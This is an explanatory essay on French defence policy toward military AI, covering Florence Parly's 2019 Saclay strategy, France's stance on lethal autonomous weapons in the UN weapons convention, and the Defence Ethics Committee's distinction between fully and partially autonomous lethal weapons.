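# Florence Parly, France's 2019 defence AI strategy and the refusal of killer robots

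## Florence Parly and the autonomous weapons debate she inherited

Florence Parly, a French politician born in 1963, was President Emmanuel Macron's armed forces minister from June 2017 to May 2022. Her main contribution to the debate on military AI is her speech *Intelligence artificielle et défense*, given at Saclay, south of Paris, on 5 April 2019. She presented a strategy for putting AI into all French military systems and promised that France would never deploy weapons that kill outside human control. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots" and want a treaty that bans them everywhere. France shared much of their unease but declined to support the treaty. It already held both views when Parly took office. It had taken its first public position in May 2013 and had helped to start the diplomatic process she inherited.

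### From the budget to the armed forces

Parly worked in public finance and transport before moving to defence. She studied at Sciences Po and the École nationale d'administration, the school that trained much of France's senior civil service, and in 1997 became budget adviser to the Socialist prime minister Lionel Jospin. She served in his government as secretary of state for the budget, a junior post at the finance ministry, from 3 January 2000 to 6 May 2002. She stood for parliament in the Yonne that year and lost in the second round. After two years on the regional council of Burgundy, she moved to Air France, where she was deputy general director from 2006 to 2014 and ran the passenger business at Orly airport. From 2014 to 2017 she headed SNCF Voyageurs, the passenger arm of the state railway.

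Florence Parly became armed forces minister on 21 June 2017, succeeding Sylvie Goulard, who had held the post for five weeks. Goulard's predecessor, Jean-Yves Le Drian, had spoken for France on autonomous weapons in 2013 and was foreign minister by the time Parly had to deal with the subject.

Funding took up much of Parly's first year as minister. *1 an d’action, un premier bilan* (2018), the Ministère des Armées' review of that year, lists 295 billion euros for 2019 to 2025 in the military programming law, the multi-year spending plan then before parliament. Yearly spending on studies and innovation was to rise from 730 million euros to 1 billion by 2022. The AI strategy later drew its funds from this law. In March 2018 Parly announced about 100 million euros a year for military AI and a new defence innovation agency, according to *Pourquoi la France doit s’opposer au développement des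 robots tueurs* (2018), a report by the Campagne contre les robots tueurs, which seeks a ban on autonomous weapons.

She also announced, in Toulon on 5 September 2017, that France would arm its surveillance drones, a decision that is easy to confuse with the issue of killer robots. The armed drones were chiefly for the Sahel, where French troops were fighting jihadist groups across a territory that the ministry compared in size to Europe. The ministry promised that crews in the theatre of operations would pilot the drones at all times, under the same rules of engagement as combat aircraft, so a person would still aim and fire.

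On 16 March 2018 Parly launched Man-Machine Teaming, a programme that went further towards autonomy. The aircraft maker Dassault Aviation and the electronics group Thales were to study AI for combat aviation, including machine learning and "decision-making autonomy". Parly gave an assurance that "the human element is constantly maintained in the decision loop". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) quoted this phrase back to her in a letter two and a half weeks later.

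Parly left office on 20 May 2022 and has chaired the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers, a public institution of higher education, since May 2023. In an interview the ministry published as *Our sovereignty, in terms of AI, means mastering the technologies*, Bertrand Rondepierre traced French interest in defence AI to 2015 and 2016 but put the breakthrough in 2019, when Parly set out her priorities. The ministry's website is not a neutral source on its former minister, but the dates fit his account, since the money, the agency and the first programme all came in the two years before Saclay.

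### Remote control, automation and autonomy

The drone that Parly armed can illustrate the difference between remote control, automation and autonomy, which people often confuse. Under remote control, a pilot flies the drone, studies the picture it sends back, picks out a truck and fires. Under automation, the drone does some of this work by following rules that a person has fixed beforehand, such as flying a programmed circuit or turning for home if the radio link fails. An autonomous drone would work out its own course of action in circumstances nobody had programmed it for, and could even choose which truck to hit. Vie publique's *Systèmes d'armes autonomes* (2026), an explainer from the French government's information site, quotes a parliamentary report that makes a similar distinction. The report describes an autonomous system as one that could even assign itself a mission or depart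 from the original intention.

Most real systems sit somewhere in between. De Ganay and Gouttefarde (2020), in *Rapport d’information sur les systèmes d’armes létaux autonomes*, a report for the defence committee of the National Assembly, borrowed a scale of six levels from Thierry Berthier, a researcher at the Saint-Cyr military academy. Applied to the drone, it looks like this:

| Level | What the drone does | What the operator does |
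|---|---|---|
| 0 | Carries out commands | Flies it, finds the target and fires |
| 1 | Copies the operator's movements and aim | Opens fire, and the drone fires at the same target |
| 2 | Picks its path and detects possible targets | Decides which of them are targets and authorises the shot |
| 3 | Moves by itself, recognises objects and proposes a target | Only grants or refuses permission to fire |
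| 4 | Selects the target and decides to fire | Can switch it off and take back control |
| 5 | Selects the target and decides to fire | Cannot stop it, short of destroying it |

De Ganay and Gouttefarde counted only level 5 systems as lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS (SALA in French), and in 2020 they held that none existed. Berthier told them that military powers had broadly mastered levels 0 to 2, while higher levels were still confined to research demonstrators. That assessment is now dated. In November 2026, Numerama's *Robots tueurs autonomes* described autonomy as already present at every stage of an attack, from observing and identifying targets to selecting and striking them. This can be true even if no level 5 system exists, since a machine may perform each step alone while a person keeps the power to call off the attack.

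A weapon's name is not a reliable guide to whether it is autonomous. The SCALP cruise missile, which French Rafale jets carry, has "autonome" in its full name, but it flies some 400 kilometres on a programmed mission, and de Ganay and Gouttefarde class it as automated. A land mine, which goes off without an operator, is also automatic, because it makes no choices.

The two deputies took their working definition of LAWS from Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, then director of IRSEM, a strategic research institute at the École militaire in Paris. It covers weapons that can operate in a changing environment, choosing and engaging a target without human intervention. The requirement of a changing environment excludes mines. States and campaigners disagree about how much autonomy the term LAWS requires, and France applies it only to fully autonomous weapons.

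The International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of the law of war, focuses on a weapon's *critical functions*, which are selecting targets (searching for, detecting, tracking or identifying them) and attacking them. One can then ask who performs each function without deciding whether the machine as a whole should be called autonomous.

*Human control* is the requirement that people set and supervise a weapon's use of force. France asks for "sufficient" control, the term it still used in its submission to the United Nations (France, 2024), while campaigners ask for "meaningful" control. An engineer can't tell from either adjective how much the operator must see or how many seconds he must have to think.

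Any such weapon would have to comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Three of its principles matter most in this dispute, and the truck on the desert road illustrates them. *Distinction* obliges the attacker to tell combatants from civilians, so someone has to establish whether the driver is a fighter or a farmer. *Proportionality* forbids an attack that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain, for instance if the truck stops in a market. *Precaution* obliges the attacker to take the necessary steps to protect civilians, such as checking again or waiting. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review the legality of every new weapon, but it does not prescribe how, and governments keep their reviews confidential.

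### The convention and its consensus rule

States discuss LAWS mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty meant to ban or restrict weapons that cause soldiers needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention is a framework, and its prohibitions are in separate protocols, each on one kind of weapon. The five protocols so far cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. A binding rule on autonomous weapons could become the sixth. Advocates of a ban often cite the 1995 laser protocol because states agreed to it before anyone had used such a laser on a battlefield.

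The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block any step. French diplomats accepted that drawback. David Bertolotti, who directed strategic affairs at the foreign ministry, told de Ganay and Gouttefarde that limits on a weapon are credible only if they bind, as far as possible, all the states likely to build it. Those states belong to the CCW, but each holds a veto there, and the countries with the most advanced programmes have the least reason to give up that veto. *« Robots tueurs »* (2026), an editorial from the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), counts 128 member states. After more than a decade of talks, these states had yet to decide whether to open negotiations, a decision due at their review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026.

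A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work, under a mandate from the member states to study a problem or negotiate a protocol. The member states held three informal meetings on LAWS, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, before agreeing to set up a formal group. The group first met from 13 to 17 November 2017, five months after Parly's appointment, with 86 states attending. A session planned for earlier was cancelled for lack of money.

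### What France had said before Saclay

France's position dates from 30 May 2013, when Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report to the Human Rights Council in Geneva that called on every state to adopt a national moratorium on "lethal autonomous robotics". About two dozen states replied, in the first multilateral debate on the subject. Pakistan wanted a ban, and the United Kingdom was the only state to openly oppose one. The French delegate said that France neither possessed nor intended to acquire robotic weapons "with the capacity to fire independently", according to the transcript Wareham (2013) made for the ban campaign in *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’*. The delegate explained that political and military leaders were fully responsible for the use of armed force, so humans had to have a role in the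 decision to open fire.

France did not take up Heyns's call for a moratorium. It also questioned the need for the expert panel he had proposed under the UN's human rights office, and argued that the discussion belonged in the CCW, with its legal, technical and military specialists. On 25 July Le Drian repeated the formula almost word for word in reply to a senator. The formula described what France had and what it planned, so a later government could change those plans without breaking any rule.

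France chaired the CCW's annual meeting that autumn, which put it in a good position to get the forum it wanted. In October, French diplomats told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that the debate raised "the fundamental question of the place of Man" in decisions to use lethal force. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *More states speak out at UN* (2013) records that they also said the debate's terms still needed clarifying and that much of the technology had civilian uses too. On 11 November, according to the campaign's *Seize the opportunity for action*, France proposed a mandate to discuss emerging technologies in the area of LAWS. The member states accepted the subject within the week. The French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel then chaired the first meeting, from 13 to 16 May 2014, which drew about 400 experts. *Terminator Ethics* (2014), an article in *Politique étrangère*,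 reports that 24 national delegations spoke.

At the third informal meeting, in April 2016, the French delegation wrote in a paper on the legal framework that France would consider developing or using LAWS only if they proved perfectly compliant with international law. This new condition leads to the same result as the 2013 principle as long as no machine can apply distinction, proportionality and precaution. If a machine ever could, the 2016 condition would allow it, but the 2013 principle would still require a person behind the decision to fire.

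Two events in March 2018 brought the subject to the top of French politics. The mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani delivered a report on national AI policy. *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* named defence as one of four priority sectors, alongside health, transport and the environment. At the end of the month, the American magazine *WIRED* published an interview in which Nicholas Thompson asked Macron whether machines could ever be trusted to decide to kill without human intervention. Macron replied, "I'm dead against that."

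Macron argued that somebody has to answer for a killing and a machine cannot, so if a machine takes the decision, nobody answers for the death. He accepted some automation, and he allowed that a machine might prepare everything and reduce uncertainty to nil. Even then, he said, "the go or no-go decision should be a human decision". Better accuracy would not have met his objection, which puts him closer to the French statement of 2013 than to the paper of 2016.

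Responsibility may not vanish so completely, because an officer who launches an autonomous weapon has made a choice that a court can judge. The Campagne contre les robots tueurs replies that the officer could only be partly to blame, since nobody can expect a commander or a programmer to foresee everything the machine will do once it is active. This argument is much stronger for a weapon that roams for hours among civilians than for one that an officer releases at a known warship. Macron did not say how close to the shot the human decision must come. His words fit level 3 on Berthier's scale and seem to rule out level 4, where the machine decides and a person can only stop it.

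On 3 April 2018 Mary Wareham, the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wrote to Parly about Man-Machine Teaming. She asked how the aircraft would remain under meaningful human control when identifying, selecting and engaging targets. She thanked France for bringing the subject to the CCW but said she was "confused" about its national policy, because the president had just called a machine's decision to kill impossible, whereas at the GGE five months earlier France had said only that it would not deploy LAWS unless they could comply with IHL. That November the Campagne contre les robots tueurs quoted Parly's public statement that the French position was "très claire" and that France does not let killer robots emerge.

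## Parly's defence AI strategy and the refusal of fully autonomous weapons

Parly spoke at Saclay as the guest of DATA IA, a data science institute whose researchers she hoped to enlist. She told them that France had to put AI into its armed forces without delay, but acknowledged that killer robots worried many software developers. She therefore had to explain how France could pursue military AI and still refuse fully autonomous weapons.

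### The argument at Saclay

Parly began by arguing that France could not risk falling behind, because the armies of the main powers were already improving their algorithms. One of her examples was Gene Lee, a former American fighter pilot and instructor who lost a simulated dogfight to a computer program in 2016. Even without some of its controls, the program could react 250 times faster than a human.

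Besides adding speed, AI could compare thousands of satellite images with data from the dark web, or watch shipping worldwide and pick out a vessel that suddenly left its usual course. Robots could clear mines and fetch the wounded. Parly expected AI to prevent both surprises and mistakes, and so help French forces respect distinction and proportionality in future wars.

Parly then turned to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which she described as weapons able to act without any human supervision, change the terms of their mission or even assign themselves new ones. She said that no such weapon existed in any theatre of operations, but that the debate about them was legitimate. France, she said, refused to entrust life-or-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control. It would not deploy such systems because they were contrary to all French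 principles and had "no operational interest" for a state whose armies respect international law. She added that "Terminator will not parade on 14 July", referring to the military parade on France's national holiday.

Parly did not say why these weapons would be useless, but her description suggests a reason. To plan an attack, a commander needs to know what each unit will do. A weapon that could drop its mission and choose another would upset the plan, might endanger friendly troops, and would leave the commander answerable for an attack he never ordered. An army that obeys the law loses nothing by giving up such a weapon, so France could invest heavily in AI and still keep its promise. A state that cared little whom it killed might still find the weapon useful. Parly feared that "irresponsible states" would build LAWS one day, or that armed groups would get hold of them.

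The argument is much weaker for a weapon that keeps to its mission. Suppose a commander sends a drone over a stretch of desert for an hour to destroy armed pickup trucks, and lets the drone select which trucks to hit. Many armies would want such a drone because it would work after the radio link failed and one operator could send out fifty. If France refuses it, it has to do so on principle and give up these advantages. Macron's rule that a human must take the go or no-go decision would forbid the drone. Parly presented her own formula as Macron's, but hers covers only a machine beyond all human control, and here a commander has chosen the place, the hour and the type of target.

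In December 2019, Defense News published an English article under Parly's name that made the same case in much the same words. In this version, Terminator would "never march down the Champs-Elysées on Bastille Day". The promise in both texts concerns deployment, and neither rules out research on fully autonomous weapons, although it would be odd to spend money on something with no operational interest.

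### Sufficient control and unreliable machines

Parly set three principles for the AI that France would develop: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the permanent responsibility of command. She applied them to all weapons, whatever their degree of automation "or even autonomy", which implies that she expected some autonomy in French systems. People were to define and approve each system's rules of operation, use and engagement, and keep sufficient control over it in the field, but she did not require a person to approve each shot. She also announced an ethics committee to watch over the principles.

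A stricter legal review was meant to help enforce the first principle. Programme directors, military staffs and lawyers would examine new weapons together, as part of a wider reform of arms programmes. AI makes this review harder. Engineers can fire a shell a thousand times and describe what it does, but the behaviour of a system trained on data depends partly on situations nobody has tested. Bertrand Rondepierre, by then head of the ministry's AI agency, told deputies at a hearing that he thought AI changed the kind of proof the ministry had to supply, without calling the legal reviews into question (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025).

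Parly openly acknowledged AI's technical risks. She said that a bad film recommendation spoils an evening, but that reliability becomes a major issue when a machine is looking for a naval mine. An enemy could manipulate training data so that a system learns to overlook something, and people could pass their own biases on to the algorithms. A piece of tape could make image recognition fail, because small changes that a person would ignore can confuse it. Hackers could also break in remotely. Any of these faults could make a weapon strike the wrong target while everyone in the chain of command believed they were obeying the law.

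Parly's remedies included a guide to the controlled development of AI systems, which the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the ministry's procurement agency, was writing. Every system had to work in the worst conditions, and crews would train to manage when some of the controls failed, as French pilots still learn to fly by sight. She did not think an outright ban could settle such questions, since they also arise for driverless cars. That comparison holds for reliability, but it does not address Macron's objection about who would be responsible for a killing.

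### The task force's plan

In September 2019, a ministry working group, the Task Force IA (2019), completed the detailed plan, *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la défense*. The plan listed seven areas for investment, up from the six Parly had named, adding administration and health, which she had mentioned only as further possibilities.

| Priority area | What Parly had in mind at Saclay |
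|---|---|
| Decision and planning support | Better options for commanders who have less and less time |
| Intelligence | Searching masses of data for useful links |
| Collaborative combat | Aircraft, tanks, ships and drones that communicate and act together |
| Robotics | Swarms of underwater robots to clear mines, and land robots to carry loads |
| Cyberspace | Countering attacks too fast for people alone |
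| Logistics and maintenance | Predicting engine faults on frigates and on Rafale and C-130J aircraft |
| Administration and health | No specific project |

Most of these uses of AI, such as predicting when a frigate's engine will fail, have little to do with killer robots. Collaborative combat and robotics raise the question of who decides to kill, because they connect sensors to weapons or put machines where soldiers used to be. Parly had already accepted that human action alone would be too slow in cyberspace.

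The task force gave more attention than the speech to the dangers military AI creates between states, including faster escalation and an arms race. If two governments in a crisis both rely on machines that propose a response within seconds, each has less time to find out whether the first alarm was false. Neither can inspect the other's software, so each has a reason to assume the worst and build more such systems. France's restraint does little to reduce these dangers, since a French system that only advises a commander still shortens the time an opponent believes it has.

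To manage the risks at home, the Task Force IA wanted the depth of risk analysis to depend on how critical each function is. Software that identifies targets needs far more testing than software that forecasts demand for spare parts, because an error may kill a family rather than ground an aircraft. This is a sensible way to spend limited effort, but it can fail when a system is put to a new use. If software that sorts satellite images for an archive begins to supply a list of targets, the original risk analysis is no longer adequate, even though the software is the same.

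The plan also treated data as a matter of sovereignty. The ministry collected large amounts of data but, by Parly's account, lost or wasted some of it because it lacked the tools to store and process it. She wanted the services to share their data and asked defence companies not to hold on to data as their property. A country that depends on foreign suppliers may lose access in a crisis or reveal what its forces are looking at, though such suppliers would have been a quick solution. Parly insisted that French and European firms could provide what the ministry needed, including AI that could run on board a vehicle with little data and energy.

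### The money and the people

Parly promised 100 million euros a year from 2019 to 2025 for "the core of AI". This adds up to 700 million, consistent with the task force's figure of more than 700 million for equipment and studies. The task force also listed nearly 430 million for upstream research, the early work that precedes a weapons programme. That sum is presumably part of the larger one, since upstream research is a kind of study. Neither total includes all the AI built into aircraft, ships and vehicles. Parly said the true effort was much larger because it touched every arms programme, from the Rafale to Scorpion, the army's new family of networked armoured vehicles.

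Her March 2018 announcement had used the same figure with a different meaning. Le Journal de l'Aviation reported it as the budget that the new Defence Innovation Agency (AID) would gradually reach. About 60 million of this was for studies, up from 10 million at the time. The two promises overlap, so adding them together would count some of the money twice.

AID opened in September 2018 under the DGA to bring start-ups, small firms and laboratories into defence work and to shorten development through quick experiments. It housed the AI coordination unit, a multidisciplinary team of about ten experts. Parly wanted this team to coordinate the ministry's work and did not want a separate "AI army". The unit would draw on a network of 200 specialists by 2023, four times the 50 recruits she had announced in 2018. About a hundred of the specialists would be at the DGA's information technology centre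 in Bruz, near Rennes. Because the unit was so small, it could advise and connect people, while the DGA and the armed forces kept running their own programmes.

The main shared tool was Artemis, a French platform for processing very large amounts of data. It began with an innovation partnership in 2017 and became a national programme in 2018. It provides computing power, security and software modules that other teams can build applications on. An analyst could use it to search satellite images, and a mechanic could use it to study flight data for signs of wear.

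### What two years had produced

On 10 May 2021 Parly went to the air base at Creil, north of Paris, to review the results. According to the text the Ministère des Armées published, spending was on track, with 102 million euros in 2020 and more than 110 million planned for 2021. She put the total for 2019 to 2025 at "more than half a billion", which was lower and less precise than the task force's figure, and did not explain the difference. Small firms and laboratories had received nearly 35 percent of AI investment in 2019 and 2020. The DGA's guide had reached its second version, and the ministry had shared it with industry.

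Recruitment was slower. The ministry had hired 73 specialists since 2019 and still aimed for 200 by 2023. At that pace, it would have had about 160 by the end of 2023. Parly said the obstacle was the attraction of big technology companies for young engineers.

Artemis had reached the demonstrator stage. Teams had tried it on soldiers' health records, equipment fleets, maritime surveillance and cyber defence, and Parly said the ministry was ready to prepare for industrial-scale production. Thales and the computing company Atos were forming a joint venture, Athea, for this purpose. The DGA's *Le ministère des Armées lance la réalisation du projet ARTEMIS.IA* (2022) dates the first order to 24 June 2022, a little over a year later and five weeks after Parly left office.

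At Creil she also gave a new argument for using AI to speed up decisions. France was developing hypersonic gliders, missiles that would travel at 6,000 to 7,000 kilometres an hour and could get from Dunkirk to Nice in 12 minutes. She said that even the greatest human intelligence struggles when thousands of lives depend on a decision that must be made in a few tens of minutes, whereas AI could run through every scenario and possible response in record time.

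This is a good argument for AI that advises but a poor one for AI that fires, and Parly did not use it to justify the latter. In the same speech she said that France "says and will always say no to killer robots". But the argument has no clear limit that would preserve human judgment. If 12 minutes are too few for a commander to think through the options unaided, they may also be too few to check the machine's list, and he may approve the top option without making a real decision. Escalation, which the task force feared, would also be more likely if many commanders reacted at this speed. Parly's answer was that the ethics committee would serve as a compass, so that researchers could explore every possibility without crossing the red lines.

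### From the coordination unit to AMIAD

Parly's successor, Sébastien Lecornu, replaced the light coordination unit inside AID with a new ministerial agency for defence AI, AMIAD, which began work on 1 May 2024 and reports directly to the minister. The ethics committee's *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* presents the ministry's instruction of 18 January 2024 as an expansion of the 2019 strategy.

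Rondepierre told deputies in January 2025 that AMIAD had taken over about fifty experts from existing teams. This shows how few people had worked on AI at the centre, though the ministry may still have met its target of 200, since the network also covered other services. The agency had 105 staff on 1 January 2025 and a target of 300 for 2026. It had hired fifty to sixty experts in a few months, compared with 73 in the first two years of Parly's plan. Rondepierre said that salary was no longer an obstacle because of new pay scales. He also wanted the ministry to build some AI itself, after decades of leaving such work to contractors. In March 2026, *Innovation* (2026), published by AASSDN, an association of former French intelligence personnel, still gave 300 as the target for the end of that year.

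The military programming law for 2024 to 2030 also raised the budget, setting aside about 2 billion euros for defence AI. That is about 285 million a year, nearly three times Parly's annual sum, though the comparison is rough because the new total covers a very wide range of uses. In April 2026 deputies at the Assemblée nationale rejected an amendment that would have reserved 500 million of the 2 billion for AI in command. AMIAD does not control all the money. Rondepierre said he had chosen to leave many programmes, including the combat drone, with the DGA.

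AID continues as a general innovation agency and committed more than 1.2 billion euros in 2025, according to Theatrum Belli's *DGA bilan d'activités 2025* (2026). Artemis is also in service. When the Ministère des Armées announced a new generative AI platform for its staff, it listed Artemis as the secure base on which it deploys AI services.

Sovereignty in defence AI has proved hard to achieve. The ministry opened a classified supercomputer at Suresnes, near Paris, in September 2025, and one of its suppliers is the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise. On 19 June 2026 Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, declared defence AI an essential security interest. The Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) explains that this status allows exceptional purchasing procedures under European law, which can cut delays from months to weeks. Its stated aim is to control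 the dependencies that the ministry accepts, which is more modest than having none. In November La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reported that the DGA was rewriting its contracts to require weapons makers to leave room for AI from start-ups and AMIAD. In 2019 Parly had asked industry to do much the same voluntarily.

AMIAD's projects have also moved closer to combat. Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, lists the command system Arcadia and the robot unit Pendragon, along with a partnership with the French company Mistral AI.

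At the 2025 hearing, Aurélien Saintoul, a left-wing deputy, asked Rondepierre about killer robots. Rondepierre said that France did not develop such technology but had to study it because its enemies might use it. He then described a problem familiar from the war in Ukraine, where jamming can cut the radio link to a drone at the moment of the strike, so nobody can approve the shot. He said command must therefore give the drone a clear order beforehand setting the conditions for opening fire, and remains responsible for what follows. If such a drone also picks out its own target, nobody can stop it, so it would count as a LAWS at level 5 on Berthier's scale. It would not be a LAWS by Parly's description at Saclay, because it never leaves the mission its commander gave it.

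## The Defence Ethics Committee and its line between full and partial autonomy

The drone Rondepierre described, which loses its radio link and attacks on orders given beforehand, fits a category the Defence Ethics Committee had defined almost four years earlier. Parly had announced this advisory body at Saclay. In an opinion of 29 April 2021, the committee explained which autonomous weapons France should refuse and which it could accept under conditions. It called the acceptable kind partially autonomous lethal weapon systems, or PALWS (SALIA in French).

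### A committee inside the ministry

Parly signed the order creating the committee on 17 July 2019, named its 18 members that December and launched it on 10 January 2020. Its chair was Bernard Pêcheur, an honorary section president of the Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser and France's highest administrative court. The vice-chair, General Henri Bentégeat, had been chief of the defence staff from 2002 to 2006, according to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Liste des membres du comité d'éthique de la défense*.

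The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' founding order, *Arrêté portant création du comité d'éthique de la défense* (2019), sets out the committee's powers. The minister, the chief of the defence staff, the head of the DGA and the ministry's secretary general for administration can each refer questions to the committee, and its chair can take up other subjects himself. Members may see classified information. They meet in private and give their opinions to the minister, who decides whether to publish them. They cannot stop a programme, and they may not deal with the conduct of operations, so they can advise on what kind of weapon France should build but not examine a particular strike.

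The order did little to secure the committee's independence. Only the chair had to come from outside the ministry. The three officials who could refer questions to the committee nominated eight of its members, and the minister appointed all 18. The 2021 membership list includes eight people who then worked for the ministry or the armed forces. One was a legal adviser at the DGA, and another was Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, who ran IRSEM. Some of the others, such as a professor of neurology and the president of a bank, had careers outside defence.

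In her launch speech, *Lancement du comité d'éthique de la Défense* (2020), Parly asked the members to speak and think freely. But when she referred autonomous weapons to them, she repeated the refusal she had given at Saclay, which gave them part of the answer in advance. She added that their work would help the ministry answer attacks on military AI. The members could have told her that her refusal was too narrow, but that would have embarrassed the minister who had just appointed them.

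In the committee's favour, the ministry has published all seven opinions that Pêcheur listed for deputies in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2025). The first, on the augmented soldier, came out on 4 December 2020 (IRSEM, 2021). It accepted non-invasive enhancement but rejected practices such as genetic engineering, according to Jeangène Vilmer's *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (2021).

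### Who sets the weapon's rules

The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) warns against words that make machines sound human. The committee argues that a weapon never sets its own rules as a person does, because people wrote its software, including any rule that lets it disregard other rules. It uses "autonomy" as roboticists do, to mean a machine's ability to work out and perform non-trivial actions in a changing environment, within a specification that people give it.

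The committee defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as one programmed to be able to change its own rules of operation, especially those for engaging targets, beyond a fixed framework of use. It must also be able to compute decisions and act on them without human command assessing the situation.

With a PALWS, the commander assesses the situation, then assigns the machine tasks on his own responsibility within critical functions such as identifying, classifying and engaging a target. He also sets conditions and limits of time and space. The weapon must have built-in safeguards against failure, misuse and a commander who neglects his duties to assess the situation and report on it.

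The committee left merely automated weapons, such as naval mines, out of both categories. Its opinion excluded remotely piloted drones and software that advises a person who then decides whether to fire. It therefore did not cover a program that gives an officer a list of targets, even if the officer approves the whole list without reading it.

The committee conceded that, in exceptional cases, letting a weapon override its specifications could bring an operational advantage, and that a commander might find this acceptable. It did not want to rely on commanders' good intentions, so the line between PALWS and LAWS had to depend on technical safeguards and certification as well as proper use.

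### Four reasons to refuse full autonomy

The Defence Ethics Committee gave four reasons for refusing LAWS:

- They would break the chain of command, since the weapon could act on rules that no superior had approved.
- They would contradict the constitutional principle that the state must be free to dispose of its armed forces.
- They would give no assurance of compliance with IHL. The members mentioned an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features, a case that soldiers themselves do not always resolve in the same way.
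- They would violate French soldiers' commitments to honour, dignity, humanity and the controlled use of force, and could cause an identity crisis in the ranks.

The constitutional argument is the most unusual, because the committee applied to machines a principle that judges had used to keep soldiers available and obedient. Pêcheur told the Assemblée nationale that the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, recognised the principle in 2014 and 2015 and used it to limit soldiers' right to hold elected office.

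The points about command and the constitution follow almost directly from the definition, because a weapon that rewrites its orders is already outside its superiors' control. The other two points are harder to confine to LAWS. A PALWS may also encounter an armed adolescent, and it can also fire without any soldier having made a decision about that person. The committee replied that using PALWS is not in itself contrary to military honour, since their autonomy is limited and the chain of command controls their use. This addresses the concern about machines departing from their orders, but not Macron's objection to a machine making the decision to kill.

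Parly's promise at Saclay covered only the deployment of LAWS. The committee wanted France to refuse to manufacture or export them as well. It supported continued research, partly so that French forces could defend themselves against an enemy's LAWS, but wanted strict ethical and legal supervision to prevent a gradual drift towards weapons beyond human control.

The ministry accepted the broader refusal and, according to the news site ActuIA, condemned any wish to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapons. It said it would study the opinion before taking a position on PALWS.

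### Advantages, risks and limits

The committee grouped the arguments for partially autonomous lethal weapon systems (PALWS) into "5 Ps": performance, pertinence, precision, protection and permanence. Performance mostly meant speed and numbers, for instance when a base has to defend itself against a swarm of small armed drones. Pertinence meant handling large volumes of sensor data and penetrating strong defences. The members expected better precision because a machine can take more factors into account and does not tire. Protection included using robots to clear explosives so that soldiers are not put at risk, and permanence meant that a drone can stay over an area longer than a crew can.

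The committee shared the worries about escalation and hacking that the task force and Parly had raised in 2019. It added that political leaders may use force too readily when they are not risking their own soldiers, and that operators may trust the machine blindly or lose the confidence to take over from it. A machine-learning system may also be unable to explain its choice of target intelligibly.

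The Defence Ethics Committee used the Phalanx as an example of how responsibility can become unclear. This gun already defends American warships by detecting, classifying and engaging threats without human intervention. If it destroyed a friendly aircraft, investigators would have to ask who had chosen to use it in that environment, whether that person knew such an error was possible and whether the designers had documented the risk.

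The committee therefore made partially autonomous lethal weapon systems (PALWS) conditional on "5 Cs". Command means a clear chain of responsibility. Risk control requires testing and feedback from operations, and compliance requires legal reviews throughout the weapon's life. Competence covers training for everyone from operators to strategic leaders. Confidence requires engineers to qualify the critical functions and France to keep control of the hardware and software.

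The firmest limits concern the mission. Command must set the target, area, duration and rules of engagement for each mission. Only the chain of command may change the targets or cancel the mission. If an emergency calls for a new framework, commanders must explicitly approve it. One PALWS may not assign another a mission outside the original framework unless commanders have approved that too.

The committee was less strict about weapons that learn during a mission. It suggested limiting machine learning to periods when the weapon is not operating, but its guideline was only that the conditions for learning in action be clearly specified. Jeangène Vilmer described a stricter rule, under which nothing a weapon learned on a mission should be used to program new tasks without human involvement. The committee's looser wording is a weakness because a weapon that acquires new rules during a mission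 comes close to its definition of a LAWS.

### One munition under two definitions

Jeangène Vilmer listed two loitering munitions, the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, among existing weapons that could count as PALWS. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy air-defence radars. He studies the area, finds no sign of civilians and launches a munition programmed to search a ten-by-ten-kilometre square for 40 minutes and strike any mobile radar. After 25 minutes it detects one and destroys it, without anyone having seen that radar or approved that strike.

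Under the committee's definition, the munition is a PALWS, provided that safeguards keep it within its orders, because the commander assessed the situation and set the class of target, the area and the time. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) reproduces the Red Cross definition of 2016, which covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The munition did both, so under that definition it is an autonomous weapon. The classifications differ because the Red Cross definition depends on who selected the radar, while the committee's depends on who set the rules for selecting it.

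| What the munition can do | For the Defence Ethics Committee | Under the Red Cross definition |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the radar to an operator, who decides whether to strike | Neither PALWS nor LAWS | Not autonomous |
| Selects and strikes a radar within the square and the 40 minutes | PALWS | Autonomous |
| Does the same after its radio link fails, following its last orders | PALWS | Autonomous |
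| Moves to another square, or adds trucks to its targets, without approval | LAWS | Autonomous |

The munition in the last row would be a LAWS even if it stayed inside its square, because the committee's definition depends on what the programming allows. The committee required limits of time and space but set no maximum, so a bigger square or a longer flight would not turn a PALWS into a LAWS. An order to strike armed vehicles anywhere in a province for two days could still fit the definition of a PALWS, although the commander's assessment would be out of date long before the last strike.

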